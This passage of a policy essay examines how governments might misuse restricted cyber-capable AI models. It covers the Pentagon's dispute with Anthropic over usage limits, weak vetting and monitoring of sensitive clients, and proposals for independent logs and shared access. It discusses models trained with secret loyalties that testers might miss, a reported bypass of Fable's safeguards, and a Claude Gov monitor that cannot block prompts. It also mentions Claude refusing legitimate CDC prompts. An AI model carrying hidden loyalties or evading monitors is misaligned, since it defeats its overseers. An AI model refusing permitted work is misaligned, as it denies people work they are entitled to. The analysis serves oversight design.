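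Vetting is weakest for governments. A company's in-house red team, the staff who test its defences by attacking them, must prove to Anthropic that the company has a security programme. A government red team does not have to prove this, but it must supply its name, leader, approximate size and evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An interior minister leading a plot could be the person who gives that approval.

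Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. This is a sensible way to keep out foreign spies but a poor check on a US agency, because the government is then both the applicant and one of the reviewers. The Pentagon was more demanding when it vetted Anthropic, taking 18 months to clear the company to support top-secret work.

Monitoring also becomes weaker as clients become more sensitive. By default, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires data to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring, but eligible clients that already have an exemption can keep it. Anthropic plans to let clients store the records on their own infrastructure, where automated checks would still run. OpenAI treats exemptions from data retention separately from Daybreak approval, so a client can have both.

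Claude Gov, the Pentagon's version of Claude, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. This secrecy is reasonable because a military can't let a private company read its plans. But it means that a client with troops, buildings and a chain of command may face less outside monitoring than a small security firm.

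### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits to the use of Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement already allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) describes the second prohibition as a limit on fully autonomous weapons.

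In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security.

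Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

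Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in March, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports. In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company a fair chance to respond and violated the procurement law it cited. She also noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

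The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

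On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in November.

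### A client that rejects limits

Anthropic's two limits were only contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so officials could have broken them without its knowledge. The Pentagon's determination to remove the limits suggests that they still mattered. A written prohibition gives a contractor or junior official a reason to refuse an order, and gives a court something specific to enforce.

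The limits would also have covered two of the uses of a model that would most help someone seize a state: mass surveillance, which could identify opponents, and autonomous weapons, which could replace soldiers who might refuse to act against them. Neither limit concerned hacking, which Anthropic had already permitted, so a cyber threshold would have drawn attention to a permitted use instead of the two in dispute.

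A government also has powers over its suppliers that other clients lack. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to cut off every customer to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It disagreed with the order, arguing that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and approved its return to a set of US organisations.

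The order does not appear to have been related to a seizure of control. But during a disputed election, a similar order could deprive many defenders of their best model within hours. An agency running its own copy might be unaffected, because Anthropic can't shut down the models it has delivered to the Pentagon.

### A supplier that could alter the client's systems

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The California case produced strong evidence against this. Anthropic can't access or alter a model after delivering it. An update requires a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

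The Pentagon's worry about tampering is more reasonable for the period before delivery. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, it asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after they reached the Pentagon. A supplier could train a secret loyalty into a new model, and Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that testers might miss it. Government lawyers made a similar point in California when they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

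If the Pentagon can't tell whether Claude has a hidden loyalty, it probably can't tell whether a competitor's model has one either. Replacing Anthropic with a supplier that accepts every lawful use would remove the limits on the client without making the model any easier to inspect.

Some remedies for one of these worries make the other worse. A remote switch would let a developer stop a security service from using its model against parliament, but it would also let the developer disable the army's systems during a war. Giving the client complete control would remove the danger to the army but make it harder to stop the security service. This is a good reason to give some of the supervision to a body that is neither the developer nor the agency using the model.

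### Fewer holders, or a head start for defenders

Restricting a model after it crosses a threshold can make a seizure easier, because the developer and its favoured clients can use the model at full strength while most potential defenders can't. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access has created a new centre of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing had roughly 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

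Anthropic replies that defenders need a head start. In June, it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If it had released Mythos to everyone in April, criminals could have started looking for flaws on the same day as the people who fix them. Glasswing's partners also protect people outside the project. Mythos found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and once a company distributes a fix, a ministry that has never used Mythos can install it.

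This reply is convincing for ordinary crime, where open release would add a great many attackers. Against a plotter who already has access, its strength depends on how quickly flaws are fixed, because an unfixed flaw may be more useful to a plotter who has seen the details than to anyone else. In June, Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, because models like Mythos find so many of them.

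The length of the head start matters too. A few months' exclusive access could leave everyone safer if defenders use the time well. But developers release new models so often that the same clients could get one head start after another and always be ahead. Anthropic has widened access considerably since April, which reduces this danger. Its highest tier still allows each organisation only 25 users by default, and a small group would be enough for some plots.

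### Limits on purpose

One remedy is to specify what a client may not do with a model. A clause allowing "all lawful uses" already excludes a seizure of control, but the client's own lawyers will usually be the first to decide whether an operation is lawful, and the exclusions for government activity in laws such as SB 53 give them more discretion. A ban on a specific use, such as mass surveillance, is harder to reinterpret. An analyst ordered to search every citizen's messages can recognise mass surveillance without knowing how a court would rule on the president's emergency powers.

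Competition makes it hard for one supplier to maintain such rules. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A supplier that insists on limits may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Legislators could avoid this by imposing the same limits on every agency, whichever model it uses. The limits most relevant to seizures of control would cover operations against the legislature, the courts, election authorities and domestic communications networks, and would allow exceptions only with a judge's approval.

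Developers could also train a model to refuse the prohibited uses. Refusals can restrain a government client even when a contract can't. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. Those refusals hindered legitimate work, but the same approach could lead a model to refuse to help with an attack on parliament.

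A hidden refusal would confirm the Pentagon's fears about suppliers, so the developer should disclose what the model will refuse and let the client test it. A government would find it hard to object in public to a rule against hacking its own legislature, but it might still avoid the rule by splitting an attack into parts or using another model.

### Logs for courts and legislatures

Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, so the Pentagon has a basic version of the logs that an overseer would need, but no independent body reads them. A legislative committee or a court with security-cleared staff could receive the logs automatically, including the user's identity, the target and the stated authority for the operation. This would protect military secrets better than giving the logs to the supplier. Digital fingerprints of the entries could guard against later tampering.

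The overseer must be able to see the records themselves. The law that the Pentagon used in California required Hegseth to explain the designation to congressional committees and to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His letters to the committees did not describe any such measures that he had considered. An agency planning to misuse a model could write equally uninformative summaries of its records.

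Courts can compel an agency to produce evidence, but they are often slow. Lin's full ruling came six months after Trump's order, and the appeals court took more than six months to decide the petition Anthropic filed in March. The appeals court's caution in April also suggests that judges may hesitate to intervene when the government claims there is an emergency, and someone seizing control would probably make that claim.

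A faster system could send an immediate alert when an agency directs a model at a protected target. If the target is the legislature's network, for example, the alert could go to the legislature's security staff. When the agency has a legitimate reason for secrecy, such as suspecting a member of parliament of spying, a designated judge could receive the alert instead. Outside inspectors would need to verify that the client runs the model on systems that send these alerts.

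### Access for several independent bodies

Forethought's proposal to share strong capabilities among several groups would also help against a client. Suppose a security service uses a model to break into the networks of other public bodies, and each body with a comparable model has an independent 40 percent chance of detecting the intrusion. If three bodies have such models, the chance that at least one detects it is about 78 percent.

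Each additional body might also misuse the model. If each had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of the three would misuse it would be about 6 percent. This added risk is a reason not to give all the bodies the same permissions. A parliament's security team needs to find and fix weaknesses in parliament's systems, so something like Anthropic's Defense Access may be enough. The team has no obvious need for a model that will attack a power grid.

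Someone also has to choose the bodies. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation of companies and public agencies might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing's. Such an organisation could admit clients under published rules, which would reduce the developer's power to favour its allies. But a government that appointed most of the organisation's members could use it to exclude opponents, so the legislature, the courts and perhaps other countries would need a say in the appointments.

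The United States already had an arrangement that might have supported this kind of sharing. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. When Trump issued his order the following February, the agency announced it would suspend all Anthropic models on its platform for federal agencies. A legislature or court that relies on the executive for its model could lose access just when it needs protection from the executive. It would be safer with its own contract, computers and staff to run the model.
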